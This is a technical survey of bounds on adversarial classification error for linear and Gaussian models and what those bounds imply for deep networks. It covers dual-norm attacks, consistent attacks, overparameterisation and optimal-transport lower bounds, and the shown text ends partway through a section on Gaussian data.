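# Bounds on Adversarial Classification Error for Linear and Simplified Models, and What They Say About Deep Networks

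## What adversarial error is and why linear models are used to study it

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to a class, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. By 2004 spammers were doing this to email filters by padding messages with words typical of legitimate email. Interest grew about ten years later, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that neural networks with excellent test scores misclassified images after changes too small for a person to see.

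Adversarial error is the share of inputs that a classifier already gets wrong, or that an attacker can make it get wrong with a change of limited size. It is hard to compute for a deep network, which passes its input through many layers of simple operations. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, recall that finding a network's exact worst case is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm handles every instance in reasonable time. A linear classifier adds up its inputs with weights and compares the total with a threshold, so a little algebra is enough to find its worst case. This is the main reason theorists start with linear classifiers.

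### A worked example in two dimensions

A linear classifier with two classes, + and −, computes a score w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a list of weights, one for each coordinate, and b is a constant. The classifier outputs + when the score is positive and − when it is negative. The inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat hyperplane in higher dimensions.

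As an example, a linear classifier with weights of 3 and 4 and a constant of −10 has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10. An attacker may perturb any input, as long as the size of the perturbation, measured by a norm, stays within a budget ε. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, so the points within reach of an input form a disc around it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate, so the points within reach form a square. For images, an ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel change by up to ε at once. In general, the ℓp norm adds up the p-th powers of the absolute changes and takes the p-th root.

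When ε is 0.5, the most effective ℓ2 attack moves the input straight toward the boundary, by (0.3, 0.4) or its reverse, and changes the score by 2.5. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can move both coordinates by the full 0.5, which changes the score by 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. These attacks affect five labelled inputs as follows.

| Input | True class | Score | ℓ2 distance to boundary | Answer under ℓ2 attack | Answer under ℓ∞ attack |
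|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 3) | + | 11 | 2.2 | stays + | stays + |
| B (3, 1) | + | 3 | 0.6 | stays + | can become − |
| C (1, 1) | + | −3 | 0.6 | stays − | can become + |
| D (0, 2) | − | −2 | 0.4 | can become + | can become + |
| E (2, 0) | − | −4 | 0.8 | stays − | stays − |

Clean error is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Here it is 20%, because only C is misclassified. Adversarial error, which many papers call robust error, is 40% under the ℓ2 attack (C and D) and 60% under the ℓ∞ attack (B, C and D).

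The fooling rate ignores the true classes and counts every input whose answer the attacker can change. It is 20% for ℓ2 and 60% for ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ figure includes C, even though the attack changes C's answer from wrong to right. Adversarial error is at least the fooling rate and at most the fooling rate plus the clean error, so the choice between the two measures hardly matters for a classifier with 1% clean error, but it does matter for a poor classifier.

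The distances in the table are the absolute values of the margins. An input's margin is its score divided by the norm of the score's gradient at that input, and the gradient of a linear score is w. This norm is the most that the score can change under a perturbation of size one, called the dual norm of the weights, so it depends on how the attack is measured. It is 5 for ℓ2 attacks and 7 for ℓ∞ attacks, which puts input B 0.6 from the boundary in ℓ2 and 3/7, or about 0.43, in ℓ∞. When the boundary is curved, the gradient varies from place to place, and the margin only estimates the distance.

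### Whose answer counts as right

The example skips over a difficulty. Suppose the attacker moves D to (0.3, 2.4) and the classifier answers +. That's an error if the true class there is still −, but the data give true classes at five points only. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature, which differ in what they compare the classifier's new answer with:

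- its answer on the original input, which gives the fooling rate;
- the true class of the original input, which gives adversarial error as defined above;
- the true class of the perturbed input.

All three definitions agree if the classifier is correct on the original input and no perturbation within the budget changes the true label. Otherwise they can differ greatly. Diochnos and his co-authors got significantly different bounds from the definitions for a simple family of rules that output "yes" when every bit on some list equals 1.

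The last definition is closest to what people mean by a mistake, but as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, researchers usually can't measure it because nobody has labelled the perturbed inputs. Most work instead uses the true class of the original input and keeps the budget small enough that the true class presumably doesn't change. An attack that changes the model's answer but not the true class is label-preserving. With a large budget, the assumption that the true class stays the same needs checking, because an attacker could turn a 3 into an 8, and a classifier that correctly read the result as an 8 would be counted as wrong.

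### One classifier, a class of classifiers, or all of them

Statements about adversarial error vary widely in scope. The 40% above applies to one given classifier. A different line could have a lower adversarial error, which raises the question of how much lower it could be.

No line classifies all five inputs correctly, even without an attacker. C is the midpoint of D and E, so its linear score is the average of theirs. A linear classifier that labels both D and E as − must therefore also label C as −, which is wrong. Every linear classifier thus has an error of at least 20%. The line x₁ + x₂ = 3 achieves this minimum under the ℓ2 attack, because it misclassifies only C and the other four inputs are at least 0.7 away from it.

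If the classifier doesn't have to be linear, the minimum adversarial error is zero. Inputs of opposite class are at least 1.41 apart, so discs of radius 0.5 around them don't overlap. A classifier that assigns the label of the nearest of the five points is therefore correct under every ℓ2 attack within that radius.

Under the ℓ∞ attack, the squares around C and D touch at (0.5, 1.5). An attacker can move either input to that point, where any classifier must give a single answer, so it fails on C or on D. The squares around B and E also touch, so every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 40%. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, generalized this pairing argument into a theorem that gives the lowest adversarial error any classifier can achieve when two classes are equally common. They note that for a restricted class,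 such as linear classifiers, this number is only a lower bound, since the best classifier in that class may do worse.

Some published bounds apply only to certain families of classifiers, while others apply to any classifier. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, showed that when two classes are hard enough to tell apart, no linear classifier is robust, even an accurate one. They showed the same for quadratic classifiers. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) removed the restriction to a family, as did a bound by Diochnos and colleagues. Under the latter, if the inputs are uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits and a classifier errs on 1% of them, an attacker who may flip about 117 bits can raise the error to 50%, measured against the true class of the perturbed input. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness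 for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) studied lower bounds for losses other than the error rate, including cross-entropy, which is common in practice.

A bound that holds for every classifier applies to deep networks without any argument that networks resemble linear models. But it depends on an assumption about the data, and Diochnos and his co-authors concede that the bounds proved so far, including their own, don't cover the distributions that produce images or voices. A bound for one linear classifier can be exact, but it gives no information about a network until somebody shows that the network behaves like that classifier.

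### Why attacks give lower bounds and proofs give upper bounds

The usual way to estimate a trained network's adversarial error is to attack the network. A perturbation that causes a misclassification proves that the input is vulnerable, but inputs on which the attack fails might still be vulnerable to a better one. The share of inputs that the network misclassifies, either before or after the attack, is therefore a lower bound on adversarial error.

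Proving that no perturbation within the budget changes a correct answer shows that an input is safe. The share of inputs without such a proof is an upper bound on adversarial error, called the certified error. Suppose that among 10,000 test images, 3,000 are misclassified either already or under an attack, and a verifier proves 5,000 others safe. Adversarial error on the 10,000 images is then between 30% and 50%, because the remaining 2,000 are undecided.

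Both bounds can be loose. According to *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023), the lower bounds that standard attack tools give may fall substantially short of the true error. Proof methods can overestimate it. Interval bound propagation, a proof method that takes little compute, starts with the range each input coordinate can take and works out, layer by layer, a range for every quantity in the network. The resulting box contains every output the attacker can reach, and usually many the attacker can't, so an input may fail the test even when no attack on it can succeed.

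The two bounds occasionally meet. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) wrote a network's behaviour as linear constraints, with yes-or-no variables for the units that might switch on or off within the budget, and used a solver to search all the possibilities. For one classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. The exact adversarial error on that test set was therefore 4.38%. For a linear classifier, the bounds always meet and take very little computation, because the strongest attack is available in closed form.

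Some papers bound robustness, the distance an attacker has to move an input to change its predicted label, rather than error. An upper bound on robustness corresponds to a lower bound on the classifier's error.

### The linear explanation

Linear models are useful for studying adversarial error because they are easy to calculate with and because they may help explain deep networks. The argument for the second reason goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). A common speculation at the time was that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are extremely nonlinear. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that they are vulnerable mainly because they behave too linearly.

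A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the input's n coordinates. If the weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who moves each coordinate by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the score by εmn. This change grows in proportion to n, even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, each pixel contributes 0.005 on average and the total change is 3.92. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most contributions would cancel. With weights of equal magnitude, the typical change would be 0.005 × √784, or 0.14, which is 28 times smaller. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved that linear classifiers in general withstand random noise better than adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to the square root of the dimension.

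A large change in the score matters only relative to the size of the score itself, which may also grow with n. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, restate the argument to account for this. They scale the inputs to length √d, where d is the number of coordinates. For most such inputs, the score of a linear function is about as large as the ℓ2 norm of its weights, and a step of length one in the direction of the weights changes the score by exactly that norm. So a step of roughly 1/√d of the input's length can be enough to change the answer. That's about 3.6% for an MNIST image and 0.26% for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

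To demonstrate the effect, Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on clean images. The error rose to 99% when every pixel was allowed to move by 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is ink. Because the model is linear, their attack was the strongest possible within that limit, so 99% is the exact adversarial error rather than a lower bound.

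Engineers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and his co-authors hypothesised that the resulting networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". If so, the attack used on linear models should also work on deep networks. Their version, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the network's training cost with respect to the input, then moves each input coordinate by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. On one MNIST network, again with a budget of 0.25, it produced an error of 89.4%.

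They also claimed that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point where it lands, so one perturbation can work on many inputs. They argued that networks trained on the same task misclassify the same adversarial examples because the networks all resemble the linear classifier that the data would produce. But unlike a linear model, they said, a network with a hidden layer can in principle represent a function that stays flat around each training example and still separates the examples.

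*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this account "currently generally accepted". In 2022, Montanari and Wu listed it as one of three earlier hypotheses. Another is that in many high-dimensional distributions, almost every point lies close to any boundary that splits the data into two sizeable parts. They remark that this would explain why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why such simple methods find them. The third, which is compatible with approximate linearity, is that networks learn patterns that predict the class but that tiny changes can erase. Researchers have since measured how linear real networks are within a given perturbation budget.

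### Surrogates and substitutes

A linear surrogate is a linear model that theorists analyse in place of a more complicated one. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019) is a typical example of their use. In it, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues attacked a deep network that classified photographs of faces by gender. They edited attributes such as age and skin tone instead of individual pixels, and the network's accuracy fell from 99.7% to as little as 1%. Their theorem, however, concerns a "simplified surrogate model", which is one given linear classifier on data from two Gaussian clouds, with an attacker confined to a few directions. They say the analysis is "not directly applicable to deep neural classifiers".

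The literature on attacks uses the word "surrogate" for something else. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), a surrogate is a model that an attacker uses to compute perturbations meant for another model. "Substitute model" is a clearer name for this. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), the surrogate is a loss function that training minimises in place of the number of errors.

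The models analyzed in this field, like the Gaussian clouds, are often much simpler than deep networks such as the face network. Some results for linear models also apply to deep networks because their proofs never use linearity. For example, if an attacker can make two inputs of opposite classes identical, neither a linear classifier nor a deep network can classify both correctly. Other proofs rely on the weighted sum throughout, so their results may not carry over. For any bound derived on a linear model, it is therefore necessary to check which conclusions depend on linearity.

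## The exact adversarial error of a given linear classifier

A given perturbation changes a linear classifier's score by the same amount at every input, so the strongest attack is easy to find. The exact adversarial error follows from that attack.

Let y be the true class of an input x, written as +1 or −1. A linear classifier is right when the product y(w·x + b) is positive. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, the product becomes

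y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ).

Only the second term, y(w·δ), depends on δ, and it doesn't depend on x. The attacker therefore solves the same problem for every input in a class, which is to make this term as negative as the budget allows.

By Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖_q‖δ‖_p for any two vectors w and δ when 1/p + 1/q = 1. A perturbation with an ℓp norm of at most ε can therefore lower the product by at most ε‖w‖_q, where ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of the weights. The attacker can always reach this limit. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks from the two-dimensional example lower the product by exactly ε‖w‖₁ and ε‖w‖₂. Under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, and the product falls by ε times that absolute weight.

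An attack succeeds, or the input is wrong to begin with, exactly when the product starts at or below ε‖w‖_q. So

adversarial error = P( y(w·x + b) ≤ ε‖w‖_q ),

if an input exactly on the boundary counts as wrong. On a test set, this means computing each score once and counting. The derivation makes no assumption about the data or about how the classifier came by its weights. It does need linearity. In a deep network the gradient changes from input to input and along the attacker's path, so the effect of δ depends on x.

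### Gaussian classes

With a model of the data, the probability becomes a formula. Suppose each class is a Gaussian cloud with covariance Σ, centred on μ for class + and on −μ for class −, and let b = 0. The product y(w·x) is then Gaussian too, with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. The attacker lowers the mean by ε‖w‖_q and leaves the variance alone, so

adversarial error = Q( (w·μ − ε‖w‖_q) / √(wᵀΣw) ),

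where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

For example, suppose 1,000 coordinates each have mean 0.1 and independent noise of variance 1 (Σ = I), and the weights are w = μ. Then w·μ is 10, the standard deviation of the score is √10 ≈ 3.16, and ‖w‖₁ is 100.

| ℓ∞ budget | Mean of the product after the attack | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.08% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5.7% |
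| 0.10 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.15 | −5 | 94% |

These perturbations are small. A budget of 0.05 is a twentieth of the noise in each coordinate. The whole perturbation has length 0.05 × √1,000, or 1.58, while a typical input has length √1,010, or 31.8. So a perturbation 5% as long as the input multiplies the error by about 70, and one 10% as long makes the classifier no better than guessing.

With d coordinates and everything else unchanged, the error is Q((0.1 − ε)√d), so adding coordinates reduces the error unless ε is at least 0.1, the signal in each coordinate, and increases it only when ε exceeds that value. At a budget of 0.05, going from 1,000 to 4,000 coordinates brings the adversarial error back down to 0.08%, because the signal grows along with the shift the attacker can cause.

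How the signal is spread matters more. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 3.16 and the other 999 have a mean of zero. The clean error is still 0.08%, but ‖w‖₁ is now 3.16 instead of 100. A budget of 0.05 therefore raises the error only to 0.09%, about one-sixtieth of the adversarial error in the earlier example. Clean error here depends on the ℓ2 norm of the weights, while an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the classifier's score in proportion to their ℓ1 norm, which can be up to √d times larger.

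Adding an intercept b changes the mean of the product to w·μ + b for class + and w·μ − b for class −, so the overall error is the average of two Q terms. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (Shi and Ding, 2019) derives this version for ℓ2 attacks and equal noise in all directions, and confirms it numerically on a linear support vector machine. Its "adversarial rate" leaves out inputs that are already misclassified, so it equals adversarial error minus clean error.

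### Why an accurate linear classifier can still be fragile

The Gaussian formula applies to one classifier at a time. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard bounded all linear classifiers at once, in terms of distance instead of error. They took the ℓ2 distance from each input to the decision boundary and averaged it over the data. If the two classes are equally common, b = 0, and no input is longer than M, then

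average distance ≤ ½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ + 2MR,

where m₊ and m₋ are the means of the two classes and R is the clean error. The distance between the means is their measure of how distinguishable the classes are.

The bound has a short proof in the linear case. The distance from x to the boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖₂. For a correctly classified input, |w·x| equals y(w·x). The average of y(w·x) over all the data is ½w·(m₊ − m₋), which is at most ½‖w‖₂‖m₊ − m₋‖₂. For a misclassified input, |w·x| exceeds y(w·x) by 2|w·x|, which is at most 2M‖w‖₂. Misclassified inputs make up a share R of the data, so the average distance is at most ½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ + 2MR. With an intercept and class shares p₊ and p₋, the bound becomes ‖p₊m₊ − p₋m₋‖₂ + M(|p₊ − p₋| + 4R).

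When R is close to zero, only the first term is left. An accurate linear classifier gives nearly all + inputs positive scores and nearly all − inputs negative ones, so the two average scores differ by about twice the average distance to the boundary. That difference can't exceed the distance between the class means, so if the means are close together, most inputs must lie near the boundary, however accurate the classifier is.

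Inputs from different classes can be far apart even when the class means are close. The paper's example is a set of square images that each contain one line. Class + has vertical lines and a small amount *a* added to every pixel; class − has horizontal lines and *a* subtracted from every pixel. In 5 by 5 images with *a* = 0.02, a vertical and a horizontal line are about 2.8 apart, but the class means are only 0.2 apart because averaging over the line's positions removes its orientation. A linear classifier can still reach zero clean error by summing the pixels, since the sum is higher for class +. Its decision boundary is 0.1 from every image, and no linear classifier with zero clean error has a larger average distance.

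Such a bound also implies a lower bound on adversarial error. If the average distance to the boundary is at most D, then at most a fraction D/ε of the inputs can be farther than ε from it. With D = 0.1, an adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 can therefore change the answer on at least half of the images, for every linear classifier that classifies them all correctly.

A quadratic classifier multiplies pairs of pixels, so it can detect orientation. For classifiers of the form xᵀAx, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard obtained

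average distance ≤ 2√( K‖p₊C₊ − p₋C₋‖* + 2M²KR ).

Here C₊ and C₋ are the second-moment matrices of the two classes, whose entries are the averages of xᵢxⱼ. The nuclear norm ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The matrix A must have both positive and negative eigenvalues, and K limits the ratio of their largest absolute value to their smallest. The printed theorem has M where the proof needs M², which makes a difference when M is above 1. For line images of 2 by 2 pixels, one quadratic classifier has zero clean error and an average distance of 0.71 for any a, while the best accurate linear classifier has an average distance of 2a.

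Real classifiers may fall far below the quadratic upper bound. Fawzi et al. trained support vector machines to distinguish handwritten 4s from 5s and photographs of airplanes from automobiles, with every image scaled to length 1. For nonlinear classifiers, they estimated the distance to the decision boundary with a search that may miss the nearest point, so the true distances may be smaller.

| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: average distance | Photographs: test error | Photographs: average distance |
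|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| Narrow radial basis function | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

At zero clean error, the linear bound is 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs. The nearest training image of the opposite class is on average 0.72 away for the digits and 0.39 away for the photographs. The quadratic bound is 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs, and the bound for the photographs is almost 30 times the value the quadratic classifier achieved.

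The paper concludes that classifiers are fragile because they aren't flexible enough for the task. Goodfellow and colleagues instead blamed linear behaviour in networks that could in principle be more robust. The results on digits fit the flexibility explanation well. On the photographs, the quadratic and cubic classifiers were much more accurate than the linear one but no more robust, so flexibility may add little robustness unless training aims for it. Among small convolutional networks with similar error, adding a second hidden layer increased the average distance considerably, and adding a third made little difference.

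### Which perturbations should count as errors

Neither the average distance above nor the fooling rate depends on the true classes, but adversarial error uses the true class of the original input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody also listed a definition that uses the true class of the perturbed input, and this definition gives a completely different result on the Gaussian example.

Suppose the correct label for a perturbed input is the class more likely to have produced that point. With equally common classes and Σ = I, that class is given by the sign of μ·x. The classifier with w = μ predicts the same class, so by this standard it never makes a mistake, at any budget. By the usual standard, which keeps the original input's label, its adversarial error at a budget of 0.1 is 50%. All the successful attacks counted in that 50% move inputs to points where the other class is more likely.

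The right verdict depends on what the attacker is doing. If the coordinates are medical readings and someone falsifies them, the patient's condition hasn't changed, so the original class matters. If the change makes the input a real member of the other class, as with the 3 turned into an 8, the new class matters.

Shi and Ding proposed a compromise for Gaussian data. An attacker may move an input by up to ε overall, but only by a smaller amount s along the signal direction, the line joining the class means. They illustrated it with 19 by 19 noise images whose class depends only on the central pixel. Each class mean was 4 from the midpoint between them, with ε = 5.7 and s = 1.2. If the noise has variance 1, a classifier with weights exactly along the signal has an adversarial error of 96% under the overall limit alone. Adding the limit s reduces this to 0.3%, because movement perpendicular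 to the signal doesn't change the classifier's score.

A slightly misaligned classifier does much worse. If the cosine of the angle between its weights and the signal is 0.9, its clean error is still below 0.02%. But the attacker can use directions unrelated to the class, and the adversarial error under both limits is 46%. Shi and Ding concluded that linear classifiers robust to their restricted attacks exist whenever the signal is strong enough for a linear classifier to be useful, but that finding them requires better training methods.

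### Attacks that leave the true class alone

In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) assume that the class of an input x depends on a true score w⋆·x, either through its sign or through a probability that increases with the score. A model with weights ŵ predicts the class. A perturbation δ is a consistent attack if it changes the model's prediction without changing the true score, so δ must be orthogonal to w⋆ (w⋆·δ = 0).

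The dual-norm argument needs one more step to cover this case. Because w⋆·δ is zero, subtracting any multiple of w⋆ from the model's weights makes no difference to the change in score: ŵ·δ = (ŵ − νw⋆)·δ for every number ν. Hölder's inequality then limits the change to ε‖ŵ − νw⋆‖_q, and the tightest limit comes from the ν that makes this norm smallest. Call the smallest value D. It measures how far the model's weights are from being a multiple of the true ones, and the attacker can reach the limit εD. A consistent attack on x therefore exists if and only if

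εD ≥ |ŵ·x|.

For an unrestricted attack, ‖ŵ‖_q takes the place of D.

Suppose that, for the two-dimensional classifier with weights 3 and 4 and constant −10, the true score depends only on x₁ + x₂. A consistent attacker must keep this sum fixed, lowering one coordinate by as much as it raises the other. An ℓ∞ budget of ε therefore lets it change the model's score by at most 4ε − 3ε = ε, compared with 7ε for an unrestricted attacker. Input B, at (3, 1), has a score of 3, so an unrestricted attack needs a budget of about 0.43, while a consistent one needs 3.

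For ℓ2 attacks, D is ‖ŵ‖₂ times the sine of the angle between ŵ and the true weight vector. Turning ŵ toward the true weights can protect a model, and so can reducing D in other ways, such as penalising the dual norm ‖ŵ‖_q during training, which is an upper bound on D.

Vilucchio and colleagues defined three error measures:

- The robust error is the standard adversarial error, with every perturbation in the budget allowed.
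- The consistent robust error is the share of inputs that are wrong already or that a perturbation with w⋆·δ = 0 can make wrong.
- The consistent boundary error is the share of inputs that are right at first and that such a perturbation can make wrong.

For a linear model, the second is the clean error plus the third.

Suppose the inputs have independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero and variance 1, the true class is the sign of w⋆·x, and the cosine between ŵ and w⋆ is 0.9. The two scores, scaled to variance 1, are then Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9. Every measure can be calculated in the plane of the two weight vectors, so none depends on the number of dimensions. The table uses an ℓ2 budget of 1, which is about 3% of an input's length in 1,000 dimensions.

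| What counts | Share of inputs |
|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack (clean error) | 14.4% |
| Right, but a consistent attack makes it wrong (consistent boundary error) | 22.4% |
| Wrong already or through a consistent attack (consistent robust error) | 36.8% |
| Wrong already or through any attack that doesn't cross the true boundary | 62.5% |
| Wrong already or through any attack in the budget (adversarial error) | 68.4% |
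| Answer can change in either direction (fooling rate) | 68.3% |
| Answer can disagree with the true class of the perturbed input | 76.9% |

The last figure is the highest because, besides changing the model's answer, the attacker can cause an error by pushing an input across the true boundary while the model's answer stays the same.

The gap between 36.8% and 62.5% shows how strict the consistency condition is. Keeping the true score fixed is sufficient but not necessary for keeping the true class. An attacker can also move an input toward the true boundary without crossing it, and in this example allowing such moves restores most of the attacks that the condition excluded. Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a conservative lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, with the standard robust error as the upper bound. The condition is better justified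 when the class is random given the score, because any change in the score would then change the probability of each class.

#### Consistent error as standard error at a smaller budget

Let ρ be the ratio D / ‖ŵ‖_q, which lies between 0 and 1. A consistent attacker with budget ε can lower the product by εD. An unrestricted attacker with the smaller budget ρε can lower it by ρε‖ŵ‖_q, which is the same amount. So

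consistent robust error at ε = standard robust error at ρε.

For ℓ2 attacks, ρ is the sine of the angle. At a cosine of 0.9, ρ is √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44, so the 36.8% in the table is also the standard robust error at a budget of 0.44. An unrestricted attacker needs a budget of 0.66 to bring the error to 50%, and a consistent attacker needs 1.51. ρ falls slowly as alignment improves, and is still 0.14 at a cosine of 0.99.

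Vilucchio and colleagues state the equality for Gaussian inputs with mean zero and any covariance, and for noiseless classes given by the sign of the true score. They also prove that the consistent error is at least ρ times the standard error at the same budget. Their proof of this bound uses the shape of the Gaussian distribution. The equality holds for any distribution, because the two attackers have the same effect on every input, but it requires both the model and the true score to be linear.

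For norms other than ℓ2, ρ generally depends on the individual weights as well as the angle. In the paper's high-dimensional limit, for models trained on Gaussian data with or without ℓ2 perturbations, the formulas for the two kinds of attack differ only by the sine of the angle, so a cosine of 0.9 gives a ρ of 0.44 for ℓ∞ attacks too.

#### When consistent attacks exist

For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance Σ, the probability that an input has a consistent attack is 2Φ(εD / √(ŵᵀΣŵ)) − 1, where Φ = 1 − Q. In the example this is 33.7%, the sum of the 22.4% of inputs whose classification goes from right to wrong and the 11.3% whose classification goes from wrong to right.

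The covariance matters because the data may vary more in some directions than in others. Weight on a direction in which the data barely vary adds little to the spread of the score, but it increases how far an attacker can shift the score as much as the same weight on any other direction. Vilucchio and colleagues compared models with the same alignment to the truth whose errors lay in different directions. Suppose the variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on over 1,024 directions, the true weights lie along the first, and the cosine between the model's weights and the true weights is 0.5. A model with its error spread over the twelfth and later directions is then as vulnerable as a model with its error in the second to eleventh directions facing a 26% larger attack budget.

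More training data turns ŵ toward w⋆. In the paper's calculations, both the standard and the consistent error fall as the number of examples per dimension grows, and the consistent error falls faster. But if the true weights are continuous, even the best possible estimator leaves some angle between ŵ and w⋆ at any fixed ratio of examples to dimensions, so some inputs remain open to consistent attack. The paper calls this vulnerability irreducible. Discrete or sparse weights are an exception, since a learner may recover them exactly with enough data.

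### Overparameterisation

Researchers disagree on whether larger models are easier to attack. Vilucchio and colleagues studied the question in a model where d hidden variables determine the class. The learner sees only p features, made from the hidden variables plus noise, and fits a linear classifier to n examples. When p exceeds d, the additional features contain only noise. The attacker perturbs the hidden variables but keeps the true score fixed. Earlier work showed that, for standard training in high dimensions, this setup is equivalent to a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values.

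Weight on noise features increases the spread of the score, but an attacker who can change only the hidden variables cannot exploit that weight. This lowers the probability that a consistent attack exists, though the weight can also affect accuracy.

Classifiers were trained against perturbations with increasing numbers of features per example, and the regularisation and training budget were tuned for each setting. The standard robust error stayed roughly level or rose slightly, as did the consistent boundary error, which is the share of inputs with a correct answer that a consistent attack could overturn. The consistent robust error fell, and fell faster when there were more examples. Since the consistent robust error is the clean error plus the boundary error, the clean error must have fallen by more than any rise in the boundary error. Whether overparameterisation helps or harms therefore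 depends on whether the error measure includes mistakes on unperturbed inputs.

For ℓ2 attacks and a very large number of features per example, the paper's expansion predicts that both trends reverse, so that the consistent robust error rises and the boundary error falls as features are added. This prediction calls for some caution because, in the expansion, the correlation between the model's score and the true score shrinks to zero, which would take the clean error to 50% and leave fewer correct answers to overturn. None of the reported experiments demonstrates the reversal.

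One of those experiments replaced the linear classifier with a two-layer ReLU network of 256 hidden units. The data came from the same model, with 1,000 hidden variables and between 1,000 and 16,000 features. The attack was projected gradient descent, which took repeated small steps along the gradient and projected the result back onto the set of consistent perturbations after each step. The three measures moved in the same directions as for the linear classifier, with up to eight features per example. As with any attack on a network, the measured errors are lower bounds.

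The authors also used real images of handwritten 0s and 1s, and of sandals and ankle boots. The boundary error again rose with the number of features, while the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data. Checking that an attack is consistent requires a known true score, so the authors trained a linear classifier on random features of the images and treated its score as the true one.

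## The lowest adversarial error any classifier can reach

When a linear classifier has a high adversarial error, another classifier might do much better, or a low error might be impossible for any classifier on that data. To tell these cases apart, we need to know the lowest adversarial error that any classifier can reach on the data.

### Pairing inputs of opposite classes

Two inputs of opposite classes are in conflict if an attacker can move them to the same point, as with C and D in the five-point example. Every classifier fails on at least one of them. Under a norm budget of ε, two inputs of opposite classes are in conflict exactly when they are at most 2ε apart, since the attacker can then move both to the midpoint.

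Suppose a dataset has k inputs of each class and contains m conflicting pairs, with no input in more than one pair. Every classifier makes at least one error on each pair, so its adversarial error is at least m/(2k). The strongest bound of this kind comes from the largest set of such pairs, known as a maximum matching.

Some classifier always achieves this bound. By a theorem of König and Egerváry, if the largest matching has m pairs, then some set of m inputs includes at least one input from every conflict. The remaining inputs don't conflict with each other, so a classifier can label each of them correctly at every point the attacker can move it to, and it errs on at most those m inputs. In the five-point example, C conflicts with D and B conflicts with E, so the minimum error under the ℓ∞ attack is at least 40%. The only other conflict is between C and E, so every conflict involves D or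 E. A classifier that always answers + gets only D and E wrong, so its error is 40%.

A continuous distribution has too many inputs to count. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore used optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution of mass onto another as cheaply as possible. Class + is like a heap of sand that has to fill a hole shaped like class −, and a transport plan decides which sand goes where. In their version, sand travels free between two inputs that conflict. Any other trip costs 1 per unit of mass, whatever the distance. If C is the cost of the cheapest plan and the classes are equally common, then

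lowest adversarial error = (1 − C) / 2.

The matched pairs correspond to the mass that can be moved without adding to C, which is a share 1 − C of each class. Each pair forces one error in two inputs. When the budget is zero, mass adds nothing to C only if it stays in place, so C is the total variation distance between the classes and the formula gives the lowest possible clean error.

The theorem doesn't require a norm, because the attacker's options at each input can be almost any closed set. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) extended the lower bound to an even wider range of attacks. Dohmatob noted that for attacks that can move an input only up to a set distance, the bound is exact if every pair of inputs has a midpoint.

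### Why a linear classifier is optimal for Gaussian data

Searching over all transport plans or all classifiers is impractical. For Gaussian classes, Bhagoji and colleagues avoided this search by finding an attack that keeps every classifier's error at or above a certain value and a classifier whose error equals that value. Let the two classes be equally common, with means μ and −μ and shared covariance Σ.

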